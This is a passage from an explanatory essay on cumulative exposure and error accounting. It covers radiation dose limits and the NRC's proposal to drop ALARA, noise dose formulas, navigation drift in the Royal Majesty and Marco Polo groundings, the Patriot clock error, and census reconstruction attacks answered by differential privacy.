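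The result is evidence against a threshold near 0.1 gray. When Richardson and colleagues looked only at doses below that level, the estimate roughly doubled, though with a wider interval. The result also contradicts the idea that slow exposure does much less harm per unit than the atomic bombs did. But for doses under about 0.02 gray, the interval includes zero, so INWORKS cannot exclude a small threshold.

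Smoking is the most serious objection. The researchers had no smoking records for most workers, and if people in high-dose jobs smoked more, that could produce the same pattern. To test this, they excluded lung cancer and cancer of the lung's lining, which asbestos causes. The estimate changed only modestly. The test isn't conclusive, because smoking also causes other cancers, but confounding by smoking should be strongest for lung cancer.

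The dose records also contain errors. Early badges were less accurate, recorded neutrons poorly, and missed most of the dose from material that workers had inhaled. The records also leave out medical scans. The association was stronger among people hired later, but it should have been weaker if early badges were its source. Critics have also questioned the 90% interval, since most medical studies report 95%. A 95% interval would run from about 22% to 82%, so the choice makes little difference.

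INWORKS makes it hard to argue that a nuclear worker's career dose is too small, or accumulates too slowly, to matter, though it does not prove that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model holds down to zero dose.

### The US dispute over ALARA

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits", fixed values that would be sufficient on their own. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticised the current model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

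The NRC announced its answer on 1 July 2026 in a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a pure "go/no-go" limit for cancer risk, on the grounds that scientists have not established a safe threshold. The rule would keep the annual limits at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but would remove ALARA from the regulations.

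The NRC complains that nobody knows when a dose is low enough to satisfy ALARA. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the rule to telling drivers to obey a 55 mph limit and also to "drive as slow as reasonably achievable", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the station that ALARA was a fair idea but had forced companies into ever stricter measures.

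Nieh's speed-limit analogy fits badly with the linear model his agency has kept. A speed limit mainly guards against a crash, which is a single event, so a driver who stays under it has little reason to add up past speeds. If radiation risk is linear, each rem below the limit adds as much risk as each rem above it.

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions increase with the expected dose. Employers would still have to train workers above 0.1 rem a year and individually monitor those above 0.5 rem. Planned guidance would also let an employer decline any further protection that costs more than $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each person-rem it avoids. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. For example, a shield that spares ten workers half a rem each avoids 5 person-rem. It would fall under the limit at $20,000,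 or $4,000 per person-rem, but the employer could decline it at $40,000, or $8,000 per person-rem.

A fixed price addresses Nieh's complaint and is consistent with the linear model, since it values each rem equally. At the NRC's risk coefficient, $5,200 per person-rem comes to about $10 million per cancer death avoided. Companies that spend much more than that could probably save more lives by spending the money elsewhere. But a price could also have given ALARA the stopping point it lacked. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA and concluded that a clarification would not last. It presents the cost test as one acceptable method, so employers have a good reason to skip expensive protection but no clear obligation to buy cheap protection.

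The main dispute is whether doses would rise. The NRC says existing licensees would not have to change anything. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said companies would not "let everything run up to the limits", according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). Employers also have a reason to keep doses down because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the NRC's support for the linear model but said that dropping ALARA would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money", according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

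Some of the proposed changes would allow more radiation exposure. The constraint on radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year for the most exposed neighbour. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at 10 millirem a year adds a fatal cancer risk of 3.5 in 10,000, compared with 8.7 in 10,000 at 25 millirem. Plants could also apply, case by case, for public dose limits above 0.1 rem.

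Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) argues that the NRC should count extra exposure as a cost of the rule. The NRC expects the rule to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year would cancel that saving, which is only 0.02 rem for each of 100,000 workers. Leaving this exposure out could therefore decide whether the rule has a net benefit.

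Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear energy, backed keeping the LNT model, McGuire reports, though it had concerns about other parts of the rule. The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). As of early October, the NRC does not appear to have published a final rule, though one could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department, which has its own rules for its sites, has already stopped using ALARA.

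### Spending an unused dose

Under a less noticed part of the proposal, the NRC would let an employer give a worker more than 5 rem in a year by drawing on allowance the worker did not use earlier. The available dose would be 25 rem, which is five years at the annual limit, minus what the worker has received in the current year and the previous four. The total for any one year could not exceed 10 rem. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

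The NRC reasons that annual limits are "fractionated lifetime totals", because nobody can manage a lifetime total directly. Under the linear model, 10 rem in one year and none in the next carry the same risk as 5 rem in each, so an annual limit does not separate safe doses from unsafe ones.

The comparison holds only if the worker would otherwise have received the unused dose, and most would not have. A worker who has averaged 0.2 rem a year would have about 24 rem unused in the five-year account, and a year at 10 rem would give this person as much radiation as fifty ordinary years. Under ALARA, the unused allowance was harm avoided, but the extension allows the worker to receive that dose later.

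The five-year total would also restrict very few people. It lowers the 10 rem ceiling only for a worker who received more than 15 rem in the previous four years, an average of 3.75 rem a year. Since workers rarely approach that average, the practical effect would be an optional annual limit of 10 rem, subject to written approval and a briefing on the risks.

Existing rules already allow such doses as "planned special exposures", but they cap the total at 25 rem over a lifetime and require the employer to look up the worker's whole dose history. No employer has reported using a planned special exposure since 1991, which the NRC blames on the paperwork. The new process would require only five years of records.

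### One noisy shift, three doses

Noise destroys hair cells in the inner ear, and in humans they do not grow back. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, calculates a daily noise dose in OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation*:

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ).

C is the time a worker spends at a given sound level and T is the time allowed at that level, so this is the same sum of fractions that engineers use for metal fatigue. A dose over 100% exceeds the limit. NIOSH, which recommends limits but cannot enforce them, uses the same formula in NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998). The two agencies differ only in how they set T:

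OSHA: T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5)

NIOSH: T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3).

L is the sound level in dBA, decibels weighted to match human hearing. OSHA allows eight hours at 90 dBA and halves the time for every 5 dB above that. NIOSH allows eight hours at 85 dBA and halves the time for every 3 dB. The number of decibels that halves the time is called the exchange rate.

Four hours at 95 dBA is a 100% dose under OSHA's rule. NIOSH allows only about 48 minutes at that level, so it counts the same exposure as 504%. For quieter noise, OSHA's own two dose calculations give different results. One is for the permissible limit, above which the employer must reduce the exposure. The other determines who enters a hearing conservation programme, which provides hearing tests, training and ear protection.

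| Shift | OSHA, permissible limit | OSHA, hearing conservation | NIOSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours at 85 dBA | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 hours at 89 dBA | 0% | 87% | 252% |
| 8 hours at 90 dBA | 100% | 100% | 317% |
| 4 hours at 95 dBA, then quiet | 100% | 100% | 504% |
| 4 hours at 92 dBA and 4 at 89 dBA | 67% | 110% | 378% |

NIOSH halves the permitted time for each 3 dB rise in noise. Since a 3 dB rise doubles the sound energy reaching a worker each second, the total energy allowed in a day stays the same. OSHA halves the time for each 5 dB rise, which multiplies the energy per second by 3.2, so the total it allows increases as the noise gets louder. At 115 dBA, where the permitted time is 15 minutes, OSHA's limits allow a worker about ten times as much sound energy in a day as at 90 dBA.

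The traditional argument for 5 dB is that workplace noise is intermittent and the ear partly recovers during quiet periods. OSHA's formula therefore includes an allowance for recovery in T, but the allowance is the same whether a worker's four hours at 95 dBA are unbroken or split into short bursts with rests between. NIOSH also used to recommend 5 dB, but changed to 3 dB because it judged the evidence for 3 dB stronger.

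The starting level matters as much as the exchange rate. NIOSH estimates that noise exposure at 85 dBA over a 40-year working life would cause hearing loss in 8% of people, compared with 25% at 90 dBA. According to NIOSH, OSHA took its 90 dBA limit from an earlier rule for government contractors and kept that limit when it proposed a revised standard in 1974, after NIOSH had recommended 85 dBA.

### Readings that never enter the account

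The table contains zeros because the sum leaves out noise below a threshold. For the permissible limit, OSHA's rule (*Occupational noise exposure*, eCFR) lists permitted times, T, only for levels of 90 dBA and above, so quieter periods add nothing. For hearing conservation, employers must include all noise from 80 to 130 dB. The consultancy EnSafe explains that dosimeters therefore need two channels to check both requirements.

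For steady noise, the permissible limit works like a reactive guard. An eight-hour shift at 89.9 dBA has a dose of zero and one at 90 dBA has a dose of 100%, although no one could hear the difference. The last row of the table shows a subtler case, in which the dose includes the loud half of the shift but leaves out the other half, which would have taken the total over 100%.

The worker at 89 dBA still has some protection. The employer doesn't have to make the machine quieter, but it must offer yearly hearing tests and free ear protection to anyone whose hearing conservation dose is 50% or more.

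Radiation dose records can also miss exposure below a threshold. Employers must monitor individual workers only if they expect them to receive more than 0.5 rem in a year, which is 10% of the annual limit. Someone who receives 0.4 rem a year for 40 years accumulates 16 rem, and the law never requires a badge. Each employer makes the estimate for its own site, so a person with three such jobs could receive 1.2 rem a year without any employer having to monitor them. Many employers issue badges even when the law does not require them.

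A badge also can't register doses below a certain minimum, and laboratories usually record them as zero. If that minimum is 0.01 rem, a worker who changes badges every month could have almost 0.12 rem a year missing from the record. Changing badges weekly raises the possible loss to about 0.5 rem a year, because each new badge starts again from zero.

### Measuring the ear instead of the noise

OSHA's noise rule includes yearly hearing tests, which measure the accumulated damage directly. Radiation workers have no equivalent check on their dose, because no test can find the extra cancer risk in one person. The employer compares each yearly hearing test with the worker's first, or baseline, test. If hearing loss averages 10 dB or more at three pitches in either ear, it counts as a "standard threshold shift", and the employer must tell the worker and fit or improve ear protection. The tests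 can reveal harm even if the measured noise dose was wrong, but only after the worker has permanently lost some hearing.

Hearing loss is measured from a baseline test, so damage before that test isn't counted. Employers have up to six months after a worker's first exposure to do the test, or a year if they use a mobile test van. A new employer normally starts with a new baseline, so a worker who loses 9 dB in each of three jobs has lost 27 dB without a recorded shift. Within one job, the person reviewing the tests may also replace the baseline after a lasting shift, and the next 10 dB shift is then measured from the worse level.

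The noise dose resets to zero each workday. Employers must keep a worker's hearing test results for as long as the person works for them, but they may discard noise measurements after two years. Researchers who want to study cumulative noise exposure as INWORKS studied radiation therefore often have to estimate decades of exposure from job titles and surviving measurements.

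## Sensor drift: the grounding of the Royal Majesty and the Patriot clock error

Running totals and trend monitors depend on accurate readings, but instruments can drift too. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted 17 miles off course while its bridge display showed it on track. In February 1991 a clock error of a third of a second made a Patriot air defence battery search for an incoming missile in the wrong place. The ship's drift depended on wind and current, but anyone who knew how the battery's computer converted time could have calculated the clock error in advance.

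### A loose antenna cable

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the cable to its satellite antenna separated at the connector, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The cable lay exposed on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but investigators never established what had damaged it.

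Without satellite signals, the ship's GPS receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning. This method starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled since, using the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. It does not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

The wind blew from the east-northeast for most of the voyage and pushed the ship about 17 nautical miles off its track in 33 hours, an average of half a knot. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours is the time since departure.) At 14 knots, the ship's speed on the second day, a drift of half a knot changes the direction of travel by only two degrees. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

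### What the position alarm compared

The autopilot could follow a programmed route by itself, and it had an alarm for unreliable positions. The check worked as follows:

1. The GPS receiver sent the autopilot a position.
2. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning, from the speed log and gyrocompass.
3. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, a loud alarm sounded.
4. If they were closer than that, the autopilot accepted the receiver's position, corrected the course and continued its own calculation from there.

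While the receiver had satellites, this was a useful comparison between two different methods. Once the cable failed, both positions came from the same speed log and the same gyrocompass. Let P₀ be the last satellite position, v the velocity according to those two instruments, and c the drift caused by wind and current. After time t:

receiver's position = P₀ + vt

autopilot's position = P₀ + vt

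true position = P₀ + (v + c)t.

The difference between the autopilot's estimated position and the receiver's position is zero, however long the voyage lasts. Their error relative to the true position is ct, which grew to 17 miles. If the autopilot had been able to compare the receiver's position with the true one, a steady drift of half a knot would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes.

A separate alarm monitored the ship's distance from its programmed track. It also used the receiver's position, which the autopilot was steering to keep on that track.

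Step 4 has its own weakness, because the autopilot restarted its calculation from each position it accepted and so kept no estimate that went back to Bermuda. Even with a separate log and compass, it could have accepted a slowly growing error in small increments, much as reviewers accepted Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals by comparing each one with the last.

The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to read the marker that Raytheon, the receiver's maker, used. STN Atlas's engineers expected a receiver without satellites to send blanks or repeat an old position, either of which would have triggered a warning on the bridge. In tests after the accident, the receiver did repeat its last position when it had no speed and heading data. Dead reckoning, which was meant to keep positions coming, therefore prevented the warning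 that the loss of satellites would otherwise have triggered.

### The cues on the bridge

The officers had some reason to trust the alarm. In earlier GPS faults, the position had jumped about, the map on the radar screen had jumped with it, and the alarm had usually sounded. But they had experienced only sudden errors.

There were many other signs of trouble.

| Time | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
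| 9 June, about 13:12 | A one-second chirp from the receiver, then the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen | The receiver was in the chart room. Officers read coordinates off its screen every hour and missed the letters. |
| 10 June, 18:45 | A radar target where the officers expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took it for that buoy. It was probably another one, 15 miles away. |
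| 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights on Nantucket's radio towers | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing more. |
| 20:42 | A radio call from a fishing boat to a cruise ship, giving a position far from the lanes | Nobody acted on it. The NTSB thought this reasonable, as the call did not sound urgent. |
| By 21:45 | No sign of the next buoy | The second officer told the master he had seen it. |
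| After 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more. |

The ship also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. The receiver gave the right position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. That is hard to believe, because at the average rate of drift it would have been about 14 miles to the west-southwest by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

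A depth alarm might have prevented the grounding. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage they had left it at zero, the harbour setting. Set to 3 metres, it could have warned them up to 40 minutes before the ship grounded. The alarm was only a reactive guard, but it used the measured depth of the water, so the error in the ship's calculated position could not affect it.

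The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction.

### Why a CUSUM would have stayed silent

A CUSUM adds up small deviations, but one that tracked the difference between the receiver's position and the autopilot's would not have detected the drift. That difference was essentially zero from the moment the cable failed permanently, so the sum would have stayed at zero. A lower alarm limit or a longer record would not have helped.

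The difference between the two positions was suspiciously small. Real satellite positions scatter, and this receiver's were accurate only to within about 100 metres. While the ship lay at the pier in Bermuda, the scatter made an automatic log record a series of false courses. After the failure the scatter disappeared, and the same log printed a speed of 12.7 knots at every entry, although the ship was doing about 19 knots on the first day. A monitor for unusually low scatter might have revealed that the two positions were no longer independent, but not where the ship was.

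Detecting the drift required a reference with different inputs, such as Loran-C. The officers expected the two systems to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, so an alarm set at 200 metres would have sounded constantly. An alarm set at two miles would have been practical, and at the average rate of drift it would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding. A plain threshold is enough here because the distance between two independent positions already measures the accumulated drift.

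Adding more sources does not help if some of them share inputs. If the autopilot had taken a majority vote among the GPS receiver, its own dead reckoning and Loran-C, the first two would have agreed almost perfectly and outvoted Loran-C, the only source on the ship with the correct position.

The NTSB recommended that international standards require bridge systems to compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to significant differences.

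### The same mistake in 2023

*MARCO POLO* (2025), a report by Sweden's accident investigation authority (SHK), describes a similar error on a ferry in the Baltic on 22 October 2023. The Marco Polo was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn when, at 02:00, its GPS receiver developed a fault and the electronic chart switched to dead reckoning.

This time the alarms worked, sounding repeatedly for ten minutes while one officer handed over the watch to another. The officers acknowledged them but did nothing else, although the ship had a working backup GPS receiver and a switch for selecting it. The officer going off duty assumed that his colleague knew what was wrong and how to fix it.

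The chart then showed the ship drifting two degrees to starboard, when it was drifting two or three degrees to port. At 17 knots, a combined error of four or five degrees moves a ship sideways by more than a mile an hour. The ferry passed on the wrong side of an island and hit a shoal at 05:13. It shook for about 20 seconds, but the crew carried on because the chart still showed the ferry on its route. Eleven minutes later it ran aground and stuck.

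Even then, the master told the Swedish rescue centre that his ship was drifting in water 30 metres deep. An operator there could see the ship's track from its automatic identification signals and told him the ship appeared to be on a shoal. The master realised that the chart was wrong only when he checked the position again during a second call, about an hour and a half after the first grounding. By then, heavy fuel oil had begun leaking into the bay.

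SHK found that the crew had relied on a single method of navigation. Alarms went off when the drift began, but after the officers acknowledged them, the chart showed no stronger warning as the error grew.

### The clock at Dhahran

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error.

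After a Patriot radar detects a target, the computer uses the target's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only echoes from the range gate, a window around that point. If the prediction is too far off, the target falls outside the window and the battery loses track of it.

The computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and converted the count to seconds when it made a prediction. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer kept 24 bits and dropped the rest, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds in every tenth. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths, so the error was

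3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate.

| Hours since start-up | Clock error, seconds | Shift of the range gate, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,700 metres per second, which would reduce the last shift to about 575 metres. Either shift would put the Scud far outside the range gate, since the battery could no longer track a target once the shift reached half the range gate, at around 20 hours.

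The Patriot's prediction depended on the interval between two times, so if the computer had converted both times in the same way, nearly all of the clock error would have cancelled out and been harmless. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software, so the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. On the Royal Majesty, by contrast, a shared error did cancel out, which hid the danger.

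### A limit nobody calculated

The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, run for a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. After four hours, the range gate for such an aircraft would have shifted by about 9 metres. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place, ran for days and faced targets more than twice as fast.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Because the shift is proportional to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate this. They assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. US commanders had no recordings of their own because they had decided not to connect data recorders for fear of shutting the system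 down.

The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. When the attack came, the battery had been running for over 100 hours, five times the limit.

A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift below 55 metres, with the battery off for about 0.3% of the time. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so crews could presumably have taken turns restarting. Each hour of running added 3.4 thousandths of a second to the clock error, and a battery could run for 20 hours before the error became too large.

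Restarts might not have saved the soldiers, because a Patriot battery could track a Scud and still miss it. Analysts have long disputed how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed in that war.

### Resets and growing uncertainty

Restarting worked for the Patriot because its error depended only on the time since start-up. It would not have helped the Royal Majesty's autopilot, which would have taken its new starting position from the same GPS receiver. A ship in dead reckoning needs a fix, which is a position from a source outside the calculation, such as a landmark or a buoy that an officer has identified. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots only looked like fixes.

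If the fastest possible drift is u, a reset every T hours keeps the error below uT. For the Patriot, u was a constant that an engineer could calculate, but at sea it varies with the weather and the place. Currents around the edges of Nantucket Shoals reach 3 to 5 knots, so an hour without a position fix could leave a ship several miles from its estimated position. An interval that is safe in the open ocean may therefore be much too long near the coast.

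Between fixes, a navigation system can at least show how uncertain its position has become. The simplest way is to draw a circle around the ship with radius

R = R₀ + ut,

where R₀ is the uncertainty of the last fix and t is the time since then. With u at a cautious 1 knot, the Royal Majesty's circle would have been 30 miles in radius when the chief officer thought he was passing the first buoy. The shoal lay 17 miles west of the intended track, well inside it.

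Engineers usually calculate such uncertainty statistically, and the result depends on what they assume about the errors. If they assume that each hour of dead reckoning adds an independent random error of half a mile, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation after 33 hours is only 0.5 × √33, or 2.9 miles. The Royal Majesty's actual error was almost six times that, because the wind kept pushing the ship in much the same direction.

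The circle also has to keep growing until there is a real fix. The Royal Majesty's autopilot treated every position from the receiver as a satellite fix, so its circle would have stayed small all the way to the shoal. But the Marco Polo's chart was already in dead reckoning mode, and a circle that spread across the island and the shoals over three hours would probably have been harder to ignore than alarms that stopped after ten minutes.

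### False satellite positions

Ships now also face deliberate interference with satellite signals. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* distinguishes jamming, which drowns the signals in noise so that the receiver cannot get a position, from spoofing, which feeds the receiver false signals so that it reports a plausible but wrong one. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems.)

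In the best-known recent case, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. The tracking company Pole Star Global attributed the grounding to spoofing, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, but the ship's operator had not confirmed this. A gCaptain account describes the interference as jamming. No official investigation report appears to be public, so the cause remains uncertain.

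Inside GNSS reports that spoofing had made ships in the region appear to jump by as much as 6,300 kilometres, which a 200-metre alarm like the Royal Majesty's would catch at once. The same alarm could miss a false position that drifted slowly enough from the true one, because the autopilot would accept each small step as the start of its next calculation.

In July 2025 a European Union naval centre, MSCIO (2025), advised ships near the Strait of Hormuz to use a redundant navigation system or consider an additional satellite receiver, and to practise for interference beforehand. A second receiver helps with a broken cable or a faulty unit, as on the Marco Polo, but protects much less against spoofing, because both antennas pick up the same false signals. GeoGarage (2026) notes that corrupted satellite data can affect a ship's electronic chart, identification system, radar and autopilot simultaneously,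 so agreement among them is weak evidence that the position is correct. Radar echoes do not depend on satellites, even if the position printed beside them does. The Marco Polo's radar picture stayed correct all night, and an officer could have used it to measure the distance to the island.

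## Small disclosures: privacy budgets in the US census

A census office publishes totals, such as the number of women aged 30 to 34 in a city block, and promises to keep each person's answers secret. One total for a small group usually reveals little. But anybody can combine totals, and enough of them can reveal the answers of the people they count. This harm is permanent because the office cannot take back a number that others have copied, so ρ is 1 in the recovery equation.

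### Four facts about three people

Suppose that an office publishes four facts about a block where one man and two women live.

| Published fact | What a reader can work out | Possible pairs of ages for the women |
|---|---|---|
| The mean age of all three is 40 | The three ages add up to 120 | Many |
| The mean age of the women is 41.5 | The women's ages add up to 83, so the man is 37 | 42 |
| Exactly one resident is 65 or over | One woman is at least 65, so the other is 18 or younger | 19 |
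| Nobody is under 18 | The women are 65 and 18 | 1 |

None of these facts gives anyone's age by itself, but together they give all three.

The 2010 US census allowed the same kind of deduction. For one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, the Census Bureau published the number of residents by sex and age group, by race, and by sex and age group within each race. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) showed that only one set of 16 records fits these tables. Twelve of the residents are Black and four are White, and the only man aged 67 to 69 is White. Anyone who knows that man's name, address and age can work out his race from the tables.

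### Why refusing small groups fails

Statistical databases long relied on a simple guard, refusing any question about too few people. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* describes a version in which a database of N people answers only if the group has at least k members and at most N − k. Without the upper limit, a user could ask for the total for everyone, then for everyone except one person, and subtract to get that person's value.

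This is a reactive guard. It checks the size of each group and keeps no record of earlier questions. Suppose a company has 100 employees, k is set at 10, and the legal department has 19 men and one woman. A user asks for the total salary of the department and then for that of its men. The guard allows both questions, and the difference between the two totals is the woman's salary.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that users can almost always get round the rule by padding a small group with a large one. Let C be the description that fits only the woman, and let T be any half of the company, say everybody who works on the ground floor. If q is the total salary of a group, then

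q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

Together, the two added totals count the woman twice and everyone else once, while the two subtracted totals count everyone once. Each of the four groups has 50 or 51 members, so the guard would allow all four questions even if k were 40. The same T works for any other employee.

A database could instead keep a log and refuse any question that would complete such a subtraction, but two users could each ask half of the questions and share the answers. Checking every combination of past answers also soon takes too much computing.

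### Dinur and Nissim's limit

Adding a small error to every answer does not protect privacy if there are enough answers. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database that holds one secret, a yes or a no, for each of n people. Users can ask how many people in any group have a yes, and every answer is within E of the truth.

Suppose an attacker with unlimited time gets an answer for every possible group. The attacker writes down every possible list of n secrets and discards any list whose count for some group differs from the answer by more than E. The true list survives, and others may too. On any other surviving list, some people may be wrongly marked no. The true count for that group is its full size, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same holds for the people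 wrongly marked yes, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 9,600 secrets right.

Nobody could ask about every group, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that needs only somewhat more than n questions for a database of n people. It recovers nearly all the secrets if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. Dwork and Nissim concluded in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that a database must either limit the total number of questions or add so much noise that it becomes almost useless.

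### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published tables containing more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Before making the tables, it swapped some households' records between places so that nobody could be sure a record belonged to a given address. It released individual records only as a 10% sample and only for areas with at least 100,000 people, whereas the tables covered single blocks, some with one resident.

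Abowd and colleagues, who worked for the Bureau as employees or contractors, tested whether they could rebuild individual records from the tables. They had a computer search for records that fit 34 of the 180 sets of tables. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fit, if ages within the same narrow band count as equal. An outsider can verify this without any secret data. Nationwide, 92% of the rebuilt records matched a person's original answers on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, and 47% matched when the exact age also had to be right.

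When the researchers left out two tables on race, the blocks with a single solution held only 83 million people. The Bureau had cleared both tables as harmless, but adding them to the other 32 exposed the records of 14 million more people.

The rebuilt records had no names. To add names, the researchers looked for people in other files with the same block, sex and age. Commercial data from around 2010 gave 166 million links, and the race and ethnicity were right for 68 million of them, or 41%. When the researchers used accurate names and ages from the census itself, the race and ethnicity were right for 208.5 million of 268 million links, or 78%.

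### Critics who guessed

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau's early match rates had no control group. Their simulation suggested that chance would produce most of the matches. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed that each person belonged to the majority race of their block. He called this a "simple inference non-attack", because a census is supposed to tell people what the majority is.

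Abowd and colleagues later ran such guesses themselves. The table shows how often each method got race and ethnicity right.

| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | Most exposed people, commercial data | Most exposed people, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
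| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The critics are right about the population as a whole. Guessing did better than the reconstruction when the attacker had commercial data, and nearly as well when the attacker had accurate data.

Abowd and colleagues answer that the average is the wrong test, and give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of people are White. A stranger who guesses that a resident is White will probably be right, but would be just as likely to be right if the resident had never filled in the form. The census harms the resident only if her own answers make the guess more accurate. This is why the most exposed people matter, those who differ from their block's most common race and ethnicity, are the only person of their sex and age band there, and live in a block with a single solution. Guessing the majority almost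 always fails for them, but the rebuilt records are right 19 times in 20.

There are 3.4 million such people. The attack with accurate data found a link for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million, under 1% of all the people it covered. The researchers also used the confidential records to pick out this group. A real attacker could not tell whether an unusual record was genuine or had been swapped in from another block, so the attacker's success rate might be lower than 95%.

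Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. This objection is fair for blocks with several solutions, where more than two thirds of the population live, but it fails for the other 97 million people, whose blocks have only one solution, unless exact age within a band matters.

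### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison with and without one person's answers into a rule. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, presents it as protection for cases where nobody has broken into the data or misused it, and the published statistics are themselves the leak. The office adds random noise to its results, so that any result is almost as likely with one person's true answers as with different ones. Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if

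Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the odds. When ε is 0.1, the odds change by a factor of at most 1.11. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000. Suppose that an attacker knows everyone else's answers and thinks it equally likely that a neighbour answered yes or no. After a release with an ε of 0.1, the attacker can be at most 52% sure. With an ε of 1, the most is 73%, and with an ε of 10 it is 99.995%.

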